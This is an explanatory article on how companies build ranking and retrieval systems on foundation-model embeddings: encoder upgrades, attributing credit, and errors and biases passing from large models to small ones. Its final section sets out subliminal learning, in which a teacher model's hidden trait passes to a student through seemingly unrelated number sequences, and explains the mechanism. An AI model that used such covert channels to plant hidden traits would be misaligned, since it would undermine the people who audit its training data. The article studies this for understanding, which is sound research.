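*RELAY* needs less from the old system. Engineers fine-tune a new query encoder to find the right items among the stored vectors, then freeze it and train a new document encoder to work with it. Search improves before any document is re-encoded, and the same query encoder works with both old and new vectors during the backfill.

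### Learning a map between two encoders

A team can also leave both encoders unchanged and learn a map between their spaces. The simplest map is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. If a_j is the old vector of document j and b_j is its new one, orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the matrix R that minimizes

Σ |a_j − R b_j|², with RᵀR = I

The condition RᵀR = I means that R preserves all lengths and angles. If the old vectors are the columns of A and the new ones are the columns of B, then R = U Vᵀ, where U and V come from the singular value decomposition A Bᵀ = U S Vᵀ. In the shop example, R would turn the new vectors back by 90 degrees, and the vectors for shoes and boots would be enough to find it.

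Vejendla trained such maps on 20,000 of a million documents and used them to send new queries to an old index. The scores below show how many of the new encoder's top 10 results the old index still returned.

| Upgrade | Rotation | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Between similar text encoders, three datasets | 95–97% | 98–99% |
| From a smaller to a larger CLIP image encoder | 94% | 98% |
| From old word vectors (GloVe) to a modern text encoder | 59% | 72% |

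The network added less than 10 microseconds per query. Trained on only 5,000 documents, it scored above 97 percent on one of the text datasets.

These figures should be treated with some caution. Vejendla reports that even without a map, 59 to 72 percent of the results survived the upgrade between similar text encoders, and 21 percent survived the change from GloVe. This is hard to reconcile with the near-zero scores at Amazon and Alibaba. The two similar text encoders also normally produce vectors of different lengths, 384 and 768 numbers, so comparing them directly requires some adjustment that the paper doesn't explain.

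A more basic limit is that the map is trained to output the vector the old encoder would have produced, so a perfect map would only reproduce the old system's results. Vejendla doesn't test whether mapped queries do better than queries from the old encoder. The method is probably most useful when a company can no longer run the old encoder.

Maps can also convert the stored vectors to the new space. This takes far less computation than encoding the documents again, and the new encoder's queries need no changes. Wang and colleagues tested one such method, Embedding-Converter. The table compares the methods' success rates before any documents are re-encoded.

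| Method and upgrade | Old system | Without encoding again | New system after full encoding | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-compatible training, faces | 59.3% | 70.7% | 76.9% | 65% |
| *RELAY*, Qwen to fine-tuned Qwen | 61.1% | 71.3% | 74.0% | 79% |
| *RELAY*, CLIP to Qwen | 50.1% | 59.7% | 73.2% | 42% |
| Embedding-Converter, Qwen to fine-tuned Qwen | 61.1% | 72.1% | 74.0% | 85% |
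| Embedding-Converter, CLIP to Qwen | 50.1% | 61.0% | 73.2% | 47% |

Both methods recovered less than half of the gain from replacing CLIP with Qwen. No map can restore details that CLIP discarded, so a much better encoder probably makes a backfill more worthwhile and more necessary.

### Halfway through a backfill

A backfill can take weeks, and a company might put new vectors into service as they become ready, leaving a mixture of old and new vectors in the index. In one of Alibaba's tests, an older compatibility method called BT² started at 61.3 percent, fell to 13.8 percent when 10 percent of the images had been encoded again, and ended at 72.3 percent.

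The cause was that old and new vectors produced scores on different scales. Suppose relevant images score about 0.35 and irrelevant ones 0.20 with old vectors, while they score 0.70 and 0.45 with new vectors. Each group is ranked correctly on its own, but when the groups are combined, an irrelevant image with a new vector outranks a relevant one with an old vector.

Wang and colleagues corrected this by fitting a separate conversion g_v for each version v of the vectors. They chose the conversion that minimizes

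Σ w (g_v(s) − y)²

Here s is a score, y is 1 for a relevant image and 0 for an irrelevant one, and w corrects for how the examples were sampled. The conversion preserves the order of scores within each version. It raised BT² from 13.8 to 61.4 percent at the same point in the backfill, without changing any vectors. It improved average performance during the backfill in 33 of 39 combinations of method and upgrade.

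### How Meta, LinkedIn and Netflix handle versions

According to Li and colleagues, Meta's systems log embeddings from every active version of the foundation model, and each expert reads embeddings from exactly one version. A team can train an expert on the new version's logged embeddings while the live expert still uses the old version. The logging service needs a third as many machines as the live service because it processes only the items that reached users. But Meta presumably has to keep an old version running until every expert has moved off it.

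LinkedIn's retriever has two slots for models, so engineers can shift users gradually from one encoder to another during a live test. Borisyuk and colleagues add that limits on GPU memory protect the service during backfills, when extra vectors take up space.

Netflix retrains its encoder too often for either approach to be enough. ZenML's *Foundation Model for Personalized Recommendation at Scale*, a summary of a Netflix post from March 2025, explains that each retraining created work for the teams that used the embeddings and risked introducing bugs. According to the summary, even daily fine-tuning, which starts from the previous day's model, makes the vectors drift.

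Netflix's remedy, the stabilizing transformation by Zielnicki and Hsiao, has two parts. A singular value decomposition replaces the arbitrary axes with ones ordered by how much they contribute to the scores. Procrustes alignment then matches the item vectors to those of the previous run. Since each run is aligned to the one before it, all runs share the axes of the first. Engineers can add the resulting small matrix to the model as a final layer.

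Stabilized vectors from different runs still aren't interchangeable. Zielnicki and Hsiao ranked items using user vectors from a later run and item vectors from an earlier one, then compared these rankings with the earlier run's own. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the score after two weeks was 0.04 without stabilization and 0.62 with it. After four weeks, the stabilized score was 0.53. Some of this change is desirable because people's tastes change.

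### When a provider retires an encoder

Meta, LinkedIn and Netflix choose when to replace their encoders, but customers of an embedding service may have to follow the provider's schedule. Google shut down text-embedding-004 on January 14, 2026, 21 months after its launch, according to AI Tools History Archive's *Google text-embedding-004*. In February, developers asked why their requests were failing in the forum thread *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API*. Cohere announced in *Retirement of Embed v2.0 and Aya Expanse / Vision 8B* (2026) that requests to three of its embedding models would fail from April 4.

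Google made gemini-embedding-2 generally available in the same month, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Embedding 2*. Google warns that the new model's vectors are incompatible with those of gemini-embedding-001, so customers who upgrade must embed all their data again. Both models produce vectors of 3,072 numbers by default, so a database could accept a mixture without an error. Given a list of texts, the old model returns a separate vector for each, while the new one can return a single combined vector.

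OpenAI caused alarm in 2026 when it mistakenly listed text-embedding-3-small in an email about models it would shut down. It later corrected the error. In *Open Sourcing text-embedding-3-small after deprecation*, developers had already asked OpenAI to release the model because a replacement would mean re-embedding their entire history.

A shutdown harms a retriever more than a ranker. The company still has its document vectors but can no longer encode queries to compare with them, so the index stops being useful. A map such as Vejendla's could temporarily keep the index usable by converting a new model's query vectors into the old model's space. Vejendla says that training the map requires access to the old encoder, but the index already contains the old document vectors. A company that kept the documents could probably encode a sample with the new model and train the map after the shutdown.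 An encoder with downloadable weights avoids the problem because the company can keep running it.

Models that supply labels can be shut down too. OpenAI's o3 graded the training data for LinkedIn's 8B judge. A developer's list in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, gives o3's shutdown date as December 11, 2026. The judge can keep running without o3, but LinkedIn would need another teacher model if it changed its guidelines.

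### Searches that used to work

Even a clearly better encoder will get some cases wrong that the old one got right. Engineers call these negative flips. They disappear in an average, because

new accuracy = old accuracy + positive flips − negative flips

Suppose a system answers 8,000 of 10,000 searches correctly with the old encoder and 8,400 with the new one. The new encoder might have fixed 400 searches and broken none, or fixed 900 and broken 500. Users who relied on one of those 500 would notice only that their results had become worse.

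Shen and colleagues give a strict definition of compatibility that would rule out much of this. The new encoder must place every two images of different people at least as far apart as the old one did, and every two images of the same person at least as close together. Checking every pair is impractical, so in their experiments they require only a better average. An increase from 59.3 to 70.7 percent could include negative flips on anywhere from 0 to 29.3 percent of searches.

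During a backfill, negative flips can be far more common. BT²'s fall from 61.3 to 13.8 percent means that at least 47 of every 100 searches went from right to wrong. RACT, an older method, adds a training term meant to reduce negative flips. When Alibaba adapted it for the change from CLIP to Qwen, the average success rate during the backfill was still 46.1 percent, below the old system's 50.1 percent. Correcting the scores raised it to 58.8 percent.

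Vejendla examined news searches that lost results despite the map and found that many involved rare names or articles on the border between two topics, such as the business of sports. A single map fits the most common kinds of items best. On an artificial dataset where two groups of items had changed in different ways, one map kept 85 percent of the results, while a separate map for each group kept 94 percent. A team can look for patterns in its own failures by comparing the old and new systems on each search in a gold set that includes extra examples of rare names and important customers' queries.

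### Users the owner doesn't know about

The upgrade steps depend on the encoder's owner knowing which models use its vectors. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google warned about "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without its owner's knowledge. For example, an analyst might find the embeddings in a shared database and use them to group customers. After an upgrade, the grouping would still run, but customers could move between groups because the embedding axes had changed, even if their behavior had not.

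Sculley and colleagues recommended restricting access so that every user of the output must register. They also suggested keeping a fixed version of an input until its replacement has passed testing, though old versions become outdated and cost money to maintain. Netflix's embedding store automatically gives each set of vectors a version and a timestamp, according to ZenML. If downstream software also checks the version before using a vector, an unannounced upgrade will cause a visible error instead of wrong predictions.

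## Measuring how much the foundation model contributes

A company deciding whether to use or replace an encoder needs to know how much the encoder adds to the finished system. The system's overall results don't measure this. For example, Autodesk ran a live test of a new recommendation system named after its language-model vectors, but the tested version didn't use them. That version still raised clicks on customer stories by 36.1 percent and product orders by 14.8 percent over the old system, which followed fixed rules.

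### Removing the input

Hu and colleagues ran an ablation in which they trained Autodesk's retriever with and without the two 64-number language-model vectors and kept the rest of the system the same. In tests on past visits, the vectors made the retriever 9.6 percentage points more likely to include among its top 10 results the popular product that a visitor chose, and 6.0 points more likely to rank the right customer story first. Results for other parts of the site hardly changed.

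Even this comparison doesn't isolate the value of a general language model, because the retriever without the vectors still used Autodesk's general text encoder. The ablation measures only what a second language model adds to the first. The vectors also cover visits to pages outside the catalog, which the retriever's other history features mostly leave out. Hu and colleagues suggest that this extra data may explain part of the gain.

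It is important to retrain the ranker without the embedding to see what the company would lose by removing it. Blanking out the embedding in a finished ranker shows only how much that particular ranker depends on it. The ranker receives inputs unlike any it trained on and may do very badly, even though a ranker trained without the embedding might do nearly as well as before by relying on other features.

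In *Are Multimodal Embeddings Truly Beneficial for Recommendation?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained and tested 14 recommenders with the vectors for product text and images replaced by constants or random noise, which left each recommender's design unchanged. On a dataset of baby products, NDCG@10 fell by 29.5, 31.7 and 43.0 percent for three of the recommenders. The scores of two simpler ones, VBPR and BM3, barely changed. An embedding's contribution therefore depends on how well the downstream model can use it.

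Random vectors also help control for added capacity. Adding an embedding to a ranker usually adds weights, which might improve results whatever the vectors contain. *Do Recommender Systems Really Leverage Multimodal Content?* (2025) compares image vectors from ResNet-50, an older image encoder, with random vectors of the same length. Three of the four recommenders did better with the real vectors, so the content mattered for them. VBPR was one of the three, in contrast to the earlier result, perhaps because the two papers used different product data. The fourth, BM3, did about as well with random vectors on two of the three datasets.

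### Swapping the encoder

A company that already has an encoder usually wants to know what a better one would add, so the old encoder is a more useful baseline than noise. Engineers keep the downstream model's design and training data the same, but they must retrain the model for each encoder because the vectors aren't interchangeable. The table shows some of the same paper's results for clothing recommendations, measured by the percentage of relevant items in the top 20.

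| Source of the vectors | BM3 | FREEDOM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and Sentence-BERT (older image and text encoders) | 3.95 | 4.22 |
| CLIP | 3.99 | 2.91 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 4.70 | 4.02 |
| Qwen2-VL | 4.68 | 4.13 |

Of the six sources tested, the older pair of encoders worked best for FREEDOM and worst for BM3. Swapping encoders therefore shows only which one suits a particular downstream model.

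BM3's results also show that the noise test can make a model seem unable to use embeddings when it can. On this dataset, BM3 did about as well with noise as with ResNet-50 vectors, but vectors from Phi-3.5-vision, a newer model of images and text, raised its score by 15 percent over ResNet-50.

### Probes and control tasks

A trained head can do well because the embedding contains the answer in a convenient form, or because the head learned most of the task from its own labels. Researchers study this with probes, which are small models trained to predict a property from an embedding. A probe is built like a head, but its purpose is to measure what the embedding contains.

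Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language encoder. They also gave the probes a control task, in which every distinct word had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog", for example, might always count as a verb. Grammar can't help with such labels, so a probe has to memorize them word by word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

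selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Vectors from | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network | ELMo, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained layers on top of ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

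The neural network's high accuracy reveals little about ELMo, because the network could learn random labels almost as well as real ones. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity, the gap between its accuracy on real and random labels, to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on real labels by only 0.1 points.

The last two rows show why a random baseline may not be enough. A probe on ELMo's trained second layer is hardly more accurate than one on untrained layers, but its selectivity is much higher. This suggests that it relied less on recognizing individual words and more on what the encoder had learned about their use in a sentence.

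A company could run the same check on its own heads. Suppose a shop trains a head on product embeddings to predict which products customers will return. The head might just identify each product's seller and memorize that seller's return rate. As a control task, engineers could give every seller a random label and measure how well the head learns it. They could also shuffle the real labels among each seller's products. If the head does better with the real labels than the shuffled ones, the embeddings must contain information about individual products. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the same two controls to rule out a different shortcut, the position of a step in a chain of reasoning.

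Control tasks can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5 percent on a control task with random labels, although other tests suggested that the probe itself could learn very little. The paper questions whether success on a control task comes only from the probe, since an embedding that clearly identifies each word makes the labels easier to memorize.

Nor does a probe show whether users benefit, as Netflix's nearly equal live results for SeqCLIP and MediaFM illustrate.

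### Why credit depends on order

Suppose a company builds a ranker from basic features and can add features from a foundation model, its own behavior data, or both. It trains all four versions and measures their AUC.

| | Without company data | With company data |
|---|---|---|
| Without upstream features | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| With upstream features | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The upstream features contribute 0.10 if the company adds them before its own data, but only 0.06 if it adds them after. The company's data contributes 0.08 if added first and 0.04 if added second. The two contributions overlap by 0.04, perhaps because a book's description and a reader's past purchases can both reveal an interest in crime novels.

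The difference can be much larger in practice. Meta's user embedding reduced error in predicting likes by 0.64 percent when added alone, but by only another 0.01 percentage points when the model already had the user-item embedding. A team could therefore judge the user embedding valuable or nearly worthless, depending on which of the two it added first.

Order matters even more when the upstream model learned from the same kind of data that the downstream model could use directly. In *LoopFM*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at Meta tested this on public ad-click records from the Chinese shopping site Taobao. A domain foundation model supplied embeddings of each user's past interactions. The downstream model could take these embeddings, the raw ad history, or both. The table gives the AUC for two sizes of downstream model, the first as large as the foundation model.

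| Inputs added | Same size | Smaller |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5932 | 0.5843 |
| Raw history | 0.6302 | 0.6186 |
| Upstream embeddings | 0.6319 | 0.6233 |
| Both | 0.6362 | 0.6305 |

For the larger model, the embeddings produced a gain of 0.0387 when added first and 0.0060 when added last. Without the raw history in the comparison, the 0.0387 would have seemed to come from the foundation model, even though a plain list of past ads nearly matched it. For the smaller model, adding the embeddings last produced a gain of 0.0119, about twice the larger model's. Zheng and colleagues explain that a small model has trouble learning from many separate ad IDs, while the embeddings are already in a form it can use.

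### The Shapley average

The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids choosing an order by averaging over all of them. For n inputs, the credit of input i is

φ_i = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all n! orders, S is the set of inputs added before i, and v is the score with a given set. In the example with two inputs:

φ_upstream = (0.10 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.08

φ_company = (0.08 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.06

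The two values add up to 0.14, the whole improvement from 0.60 to 0.74. The Shapley value divides the overlap of 0.04 equally.

Unfortunately, the result depends on what counts as one input. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show that counting a duplicate as a separate input changes everyone's credit, even if the model's predictions stay the same. Suppose the company in the example keeps two identical copies of its behavior data and counts each copy separately. The upstream features now come first in only a third of the orders, so their credit falls:

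φ_upstream = (1/3) × 0.10 + (2/3) × 0.06 ≈ 0.073

The same problem arises when people use Shapley values to pay for training data. In an example from *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026), two providers' datasets are worthless without each other, so each provider gets half the credit. If one provider splits its data between two false names, and all three resulting datasets are necessary, that provider gets two-thirds.

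*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) proposes calculating the credit for each data point and adding up the credit within each group, so that splitting a group no longer changes its total. This works for training examples but is harder to apply to a hybrid stack, because an embedding and a click log have no obvious common unit.

Calculating exact values also takes a lot of compute, because a team has to train a model for every combination of inputs, or 1,024 models for ten inputs.

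For many decisions, the relevant gain depends on what data the company already has. A company with years of behavior data should compare the foundation model's cost with the gain of 0.06, while a new company with no such data can expect 0.10. The average of 0.08 applies to neither company's decision, though it might be a fair way to divide credit between two teams.

### Meta's transfer ratio

A company that already depends on a foundation model may instead want to know how much of an upgrade will reach its products. Meta measures this with the transfer ratio, the share of an upstream model's improvement that shows up in the downstream model. Li and colleagues trained two copies of an expert on embeddings from a smaller foundation model F1 and a larger one F2. With NE as the measure of error, the ratio is

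TR = [NE(expert with F1) − NE(expert with F2)] / [NE(F1) − NE(F2)]

In one part of Meta's apps, the larger foundation model reduced error in predicting likes by 0.73 percent, and the expert that used it improved by 0.54 percent. The transfer ratio was 0.54 / 0.73 = 0.74. Across 18 combinations of task and app section, the ratios ranged from 0.64 to 1.0. Li and colleagues note that the ratio can in theory exceed 1, because an expert can combine the embeddings with features that the foundation model lacks.

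The transfer ratio measures how much of an improvement in the foundation model passes downstream, not how much the foundation model contributes in total. If embeddings reduce an expert's error by 3 percent, and an upgrade to the foundation model doesn't help the expert, the transfer ratio is zero, but removing the embeddings would still lose the 3 percent reduction. An embedding that contributes very little could also have a ratio of 1 if a tiny improvement in the foundation model passed through in full.

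Meta's test on four tasks that were new to the foundation model, all from one part of the app, is better evidence of the model's contribution. An expert that used the embeddings had 0.40 to 0.60 percent lower error than a production model that didn't. The foundation model had seen only about 20 percent of the data from that part of the app, while the production model had trained on all of it. But the foundation model had also trained on another important task from the same part of the app, and the expert had trained on all four test tasks. The result shows that the embeddings are useful for new predictions about Meta's users, but not that they would help with unrelated tasks.

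The ratio also depends on what the foundation model passes to the small model. Zheng and colleagues report that when Meta's small models learned only from a foundation model's soft labels, the ratio fell as the foundation models grew. They suspect that a single number per example can't convey everything a larger model learns. Adding stored embeddings of users' past interactions roughly doubled the ratio. The method raised ad conversions by 0.5 percent in the first half-year after launch, and two later launches added 1.03 and 1.22 percent.

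The ratio can fall even when upgrades become more useful to the small model. If one upgrade improves the foundation model by 1 percent and the small model by 0.5 percent, the ratio is 0.5. If the next improves the foundation model by 2 percent and the small model by 0.6 percent, the ratio drops to 0.3, although the small model gained more.

Updating the foundation model can make the small model worse. On the Taobao data, Zheng and colleagues replaced the foundation model with a freshly trained one for each new period. This gave better soft labels but lowered the small model's AUC from 0.6344 to 0.6311. They think the AUC fell because the embeddings drifted, which left each user's history with vectors from several different spaces.

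### Relevance and behavior at LinkedIn

LinkedIn's experiments instead start with a language model and add the company's data. Borisyuk and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to predict members' actions in job search. The table shows its AUC for predicting clicks as they improved it, and that of LinkedIn's older system.

| Model | AUC for clicks |
|---|---|
| Language model with only the query and the job | 0.607 |
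| With fresher, better-balanced training data | 0.616 |
| With text from the member's profile | 0.640 |
| *Older system* | *0.649* |
| With the member's activity history | 0.653 |
| With better training settings and 28 percent more data | 0.673 |
| With a written summary of the member | 0.677 |

Given only the query and the job, the language model did worse than the older system. It outperformed it only after the engineers added the member's profile and activity. About three-quarters of the total gain came from more or better data about members and their actions, and the rest came from training settings. These shares depend on the order in which the engineers made the changes. For example, the activity history might have seemed more valuable if they had added it before the profile.

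Adjusting predictions for each job's position on the page made a larger difference than any of these steps. It raised the AUC for clicks from 0.670 to 0.710 in the small model that LinkedIn distilled for live ranking. People click more on results near the top, and a job's position can't be inferred from knowledge about jobs.

People search provides a clearer comparison because the first two models in the next table received the same text and differed mainly in what they were trained to predict. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

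| Model | Connect | Follow | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on relevance grades | 0.558 | 0.494 | 0.513 |
| Trained on members' actions | 0.727 | 0.815 | 0.833 |
| With balanced data and 10 times as much of it | 0.767 | 0.865 | 0.861 |
| With numerical facts about the profile and the searcher | 0.831 | 0.908 | 0.903 |
| With facts about their network | 0.908 | 0.923 | 0.933 |

The relevance model was close to chance at predicting whom members would follow or message. Most people in the results probably matched the query already, so even an accurate relevance model couldn't predict which of them a member would message. Network features, such as the number of shared connections, helped most with predicting connection requests, raising AUC from 0.831 to 0.908.

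All the models in LinkedIn's tables started from a language model already trained on general text. The tables don't include an ablation in which the same network is trained from scratch on the same action logs. Without that comparison, the increase from 0.494 to 0.815 for follows shows the value of LinkedIn's logs, but not how much of the final score also depended on general knowledge of language.

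How much the foundation model contributes therefore depends on the task. In judging relevance, o3 reached useful agreement with LinkedIn's experts using only written guidelines, so the understanding of meaning came largely from the foundation model. Meituan is a partial exception, because its teacher model needed millions of examples from its own platform. In predicting behavior, most of the measured gains came from company data.

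Behavior data can also improve the upstream model. *LLM2Rec* (2025) compares versions of an encoder based on a small Qwen language model while keeping the downstream recommender fixed. Fine-tuning the encoder on users' behavior gave the largest gain, even on datasets not used for fine-tuning. Meta's foundation model relies more heavily on behavior data, since it learned mainly from the company's own logs. Removing its embeddings shows how much the separate large model adds, but can't distinguish the value of upstream knowledge from that of company data, because here both come from the same source.

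## Errors and biases that pass from the large model to the small one

A ranker or classifier that gets knowledge from a foundation model also gets its mistakes. A student model learns the consistent errors in its teacher's labels, and a head trained on embeddings can pick up any pattern in them, including patterns unrelated to its task. Features written by a foundation model can introduce a stereotype, as GPT-4's column for names ending in "a" would have done.

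### Random and systematic label errors

Suppose a language model labels 10,000 product reviews as praise or complaints, and a shop trains a small classifier on the labels. In 1,000 of the reviews, customers use "sick" as praise. The table compares two labelers that are both right 90 percent of the time. One makes its mistakes at random across all the reviews. The other mislabels only the 1,000 reviews that use "sick" as praise, because it takes the word literally.

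| | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| "Sick" reviews labeled as praise | 900 | 0 |
| "Sick" reviews labeled as complaints | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct labels overall | 90% | 90% |
| Best accuracy the student is likely to reach | Near 100% | 90% |

With ten times as many reviews, the first labeler would give 9,000 "sick" reviews the right label and 1,000 the wrong one, so the student could learn the right answer more reliably. The second labeler would produce 10,000 wrong labels. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) expresses the difference as a sum:

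label(x) = truth(x) + b(x) + ε

Here b(x) is the labeler's bias on item x, which the paper divides into two parts, and ε is noise that averages zero.

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, apply the same reasoning to a trained student:

error ≈ KL(P‖P_S) + E[KL(P_S‖P̂)]

P stands for the true probabilities of the labels, P_S for the language model's, and P̂ for the student's. E is an average over possible training sets. More training data can reduce the second term but not the first, which depends only on the language model.

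Lu and Smith tested this with RoBERTa as the student and two small Qwen2.5 models as labelers. The table gives the student's macro F1 after training on each set of labels.

| Task | Original labels | Labels from 3B model | Labels from 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of movie reviews | 93.8 | 93.3 | 92.9 |
| Product category | 96.2 | 66.6 | 92.9 |
| Political stance in party manifestos | 79.4 | 41.9 | 60.6 |
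| Hateful or offensive tweets | 75.2 | 65.2 | 56.5 |

The language models' labels were nearly as good as the original labels for movie reviews but much worse for the two harder tasks. On the tweets, labels from the 7B model lowered accuracy by 7 points and macro F1 by 19, because the mistakes were mostly in the rarer categories. Scores also stopped rising earlier as the training set grew. The student models became less consistent too. Across five training runs on the manifestos, 82 percent of predictions stayed the same with the original labels, but only 30 percent did with the 7B model's labels.

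The most successful remedy was to label each text several times, with different examples in the prompt, and use human labels where the answers differed. This raised macro F1 on the manifestos from 60.6 to 78.0. But this method would not correct the label for "sick" if the model misread the word the same way every time.

Both labelers were far weaker than a model such as o3, so a company with a better teacher should expect smaller losses. A larger student is less likely to help. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), models of many sizes trained on biased labels for Bengali social media posts all reproduced the bias to nearly the same degree.

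### Stereotypes in labels

Some systematic errors affect particular groups of people. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) had 19 language models label pairs of texts with the same content, one in Standard American English and the other in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. The table shows how much more or less often the models answered "yes" for the dialect version.

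| Question about the text or its writer | Average difference | Models that differed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional in tone? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Angry? | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic? | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

Törnberg trained no classifier on these labels, but a student would likely receive about 90 more "toxic" labels per 1,000 messages written in the dialect than for the same thoughts expressed in standard English. It would probably learn to treat the dialect's grammar and spelling as signs of toxicity, because they would help it predict the labels. The size of the effect is uncertain because the test used only 20 pairs of messages, which the researcher had constructed.

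Names had much smaller effects than dialect, and their effect on hireability ratings was in the opposite direction. All 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable than people with White names in otherwise identical texts. Törnberg suggests that developers may have overcorrected a bias that auditors often look for. A company that tested only how names affect hireability ratings could conclude that its labeler was fair and miss the penalty for dialect.

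An ordinary gold set would probably miss it too. If 2 percent of messages were in the dialect, a gold set of 300 would contain about six of them, too few to reveal a difference of 9 points. A company could instead test both the labeler and the finished student on matched pairs like Törnberg's.

Using several labelers helps only if their biases differ. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes earlier work in which models showed different political leanings when labeling media bias. Combining such models might cancel some of the political skew, but it would not remove a dialect penalty that nearly all of them share.

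Not all studies find large demographic biases. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared models' labels with those of human annotators on four datasets. The models did not disagree substantially more with annotators from any demographic group. The choice of model, the prompt and how much people disagreed with one another all mattered more than the annotators' demographics. But this study measured whose judgments the models matched, while Törnberg measured how they treated different writers. A model could agree equally well with Black and White annotators overall and still penalize a dialect that appears in few of the texts.

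### Hospital signatures in tissue images

Embeddings can pass on a bias even when all the labels are correct. The clearest evidence comes from pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, which leaves visible traces in the images. Pathology encoders, which are domain foundation models trained on large collections of these images, produce embeddings that record the traces along with the biology.

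De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten encoders on 2,000 image patches from five cancer types and five medical centers. They took each patch's 50 nearest neighbors in the embedding space and calculated a robustness index:

R = neighbors with the same cancer type / neighbors from the same center

If 30 of a patch's neighbors shared its cancer type and 40 shared its center, the ratio would be 0.75. Over all patches, Virchow2 scored 1.2 and was the only encoder above 1, while Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's embeddings correctly identified the center 99.3 percent of the time and the cancer type 83.0 percent.

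This becomes dangerous when one hospital contributes more cancer cases than another, because the head can then predict cancer by recognizing the hospital. Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (*Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, 2024) created this situation with images from two Dutch hospitals. They trained linear heads on frozen embeddings to tell tumors from normal tissue, and varied how many of each hospital's training images showed tumors. In the test set, all the normal images came from the first hospital and all the tumor images from the second.

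When both hospitals contributed equal numbers of tumor and normal images to the training set, accuracy was above 90 percent for most encoders. When all the training tumors came from the first hospital and all the normal images from the second, accuracy fell below 50 percent, worse than guessing. The design partly explains this result, because the head had no training examples from which to learn to ignore the hospital. But accuracy also fell clearly when 83 percent of the first hospital's training images and 17 percent of the second's showed tumors, even though 5,000 of the 30,000 training images then contradicted the shortcut of predicting tumors from the hospital.

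A larger study, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026), found weaknesses in all 20 encoders it tested. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work, the hospital an image came from could be identified from its embedding with 88 to 98 percent accuracy. In one case, a model confidently classified a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue. Correcting the images' colors or adjusting the embeddings afterward reduced such errors but did not eliminate them.

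The same shortcut can inflate test scores, because a head that relies on hospital signatures will look accurate if the test images come from the same hospitals as the training images. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* therefore recommends that no hospital's samples appear in both the training set and the validation set. It also reports that hospital signatures can reveal patients' ethnicity, so a head could treat ethnic groups differently even if it is never given ethnicity data. Companies outside medicine could run a similar test by holding out all the data from some sellers, regions or camera types.

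### Subliminal learning

Language models can also pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. An instruction tells the teacher model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random-looking numbers.
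3. Software discards any answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. A fresh copy of the same model trains on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
5. Researchers ask this student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The student sometimes names cats much more often than it did before training. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how numbers can have this effect. The instruction shifts the teacher's internal activations h in a consistent direction, which they estimate by averaging over many prompts x:

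v = average of [h(trait instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)]

Adding v makes the model favor cats and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student that starts as a copy of the teacher can match those numbers by learning nearly the same shift, which also gives it the preference for cats. When Blank and colleagues undid the learned shift in the student, more than half of the trait-related behavior disappeared. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier work traced the signal to the few positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens.

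Two different models usually represent the same idea by different directions, so learning the trait does little to help one model predict numbers written by the other. In one test, the directions for various traits in a model called OLMo made it worse at predicting number sequences from Qwen. Even within a single model, the trait does not transfer reliably. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. The student named wolves in 50.4 percent of answers when its prompt began with the same standard instruction as in training, but in only 12.9 percent without it. Both teams found the effect only when they trained a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, and not the whole model.

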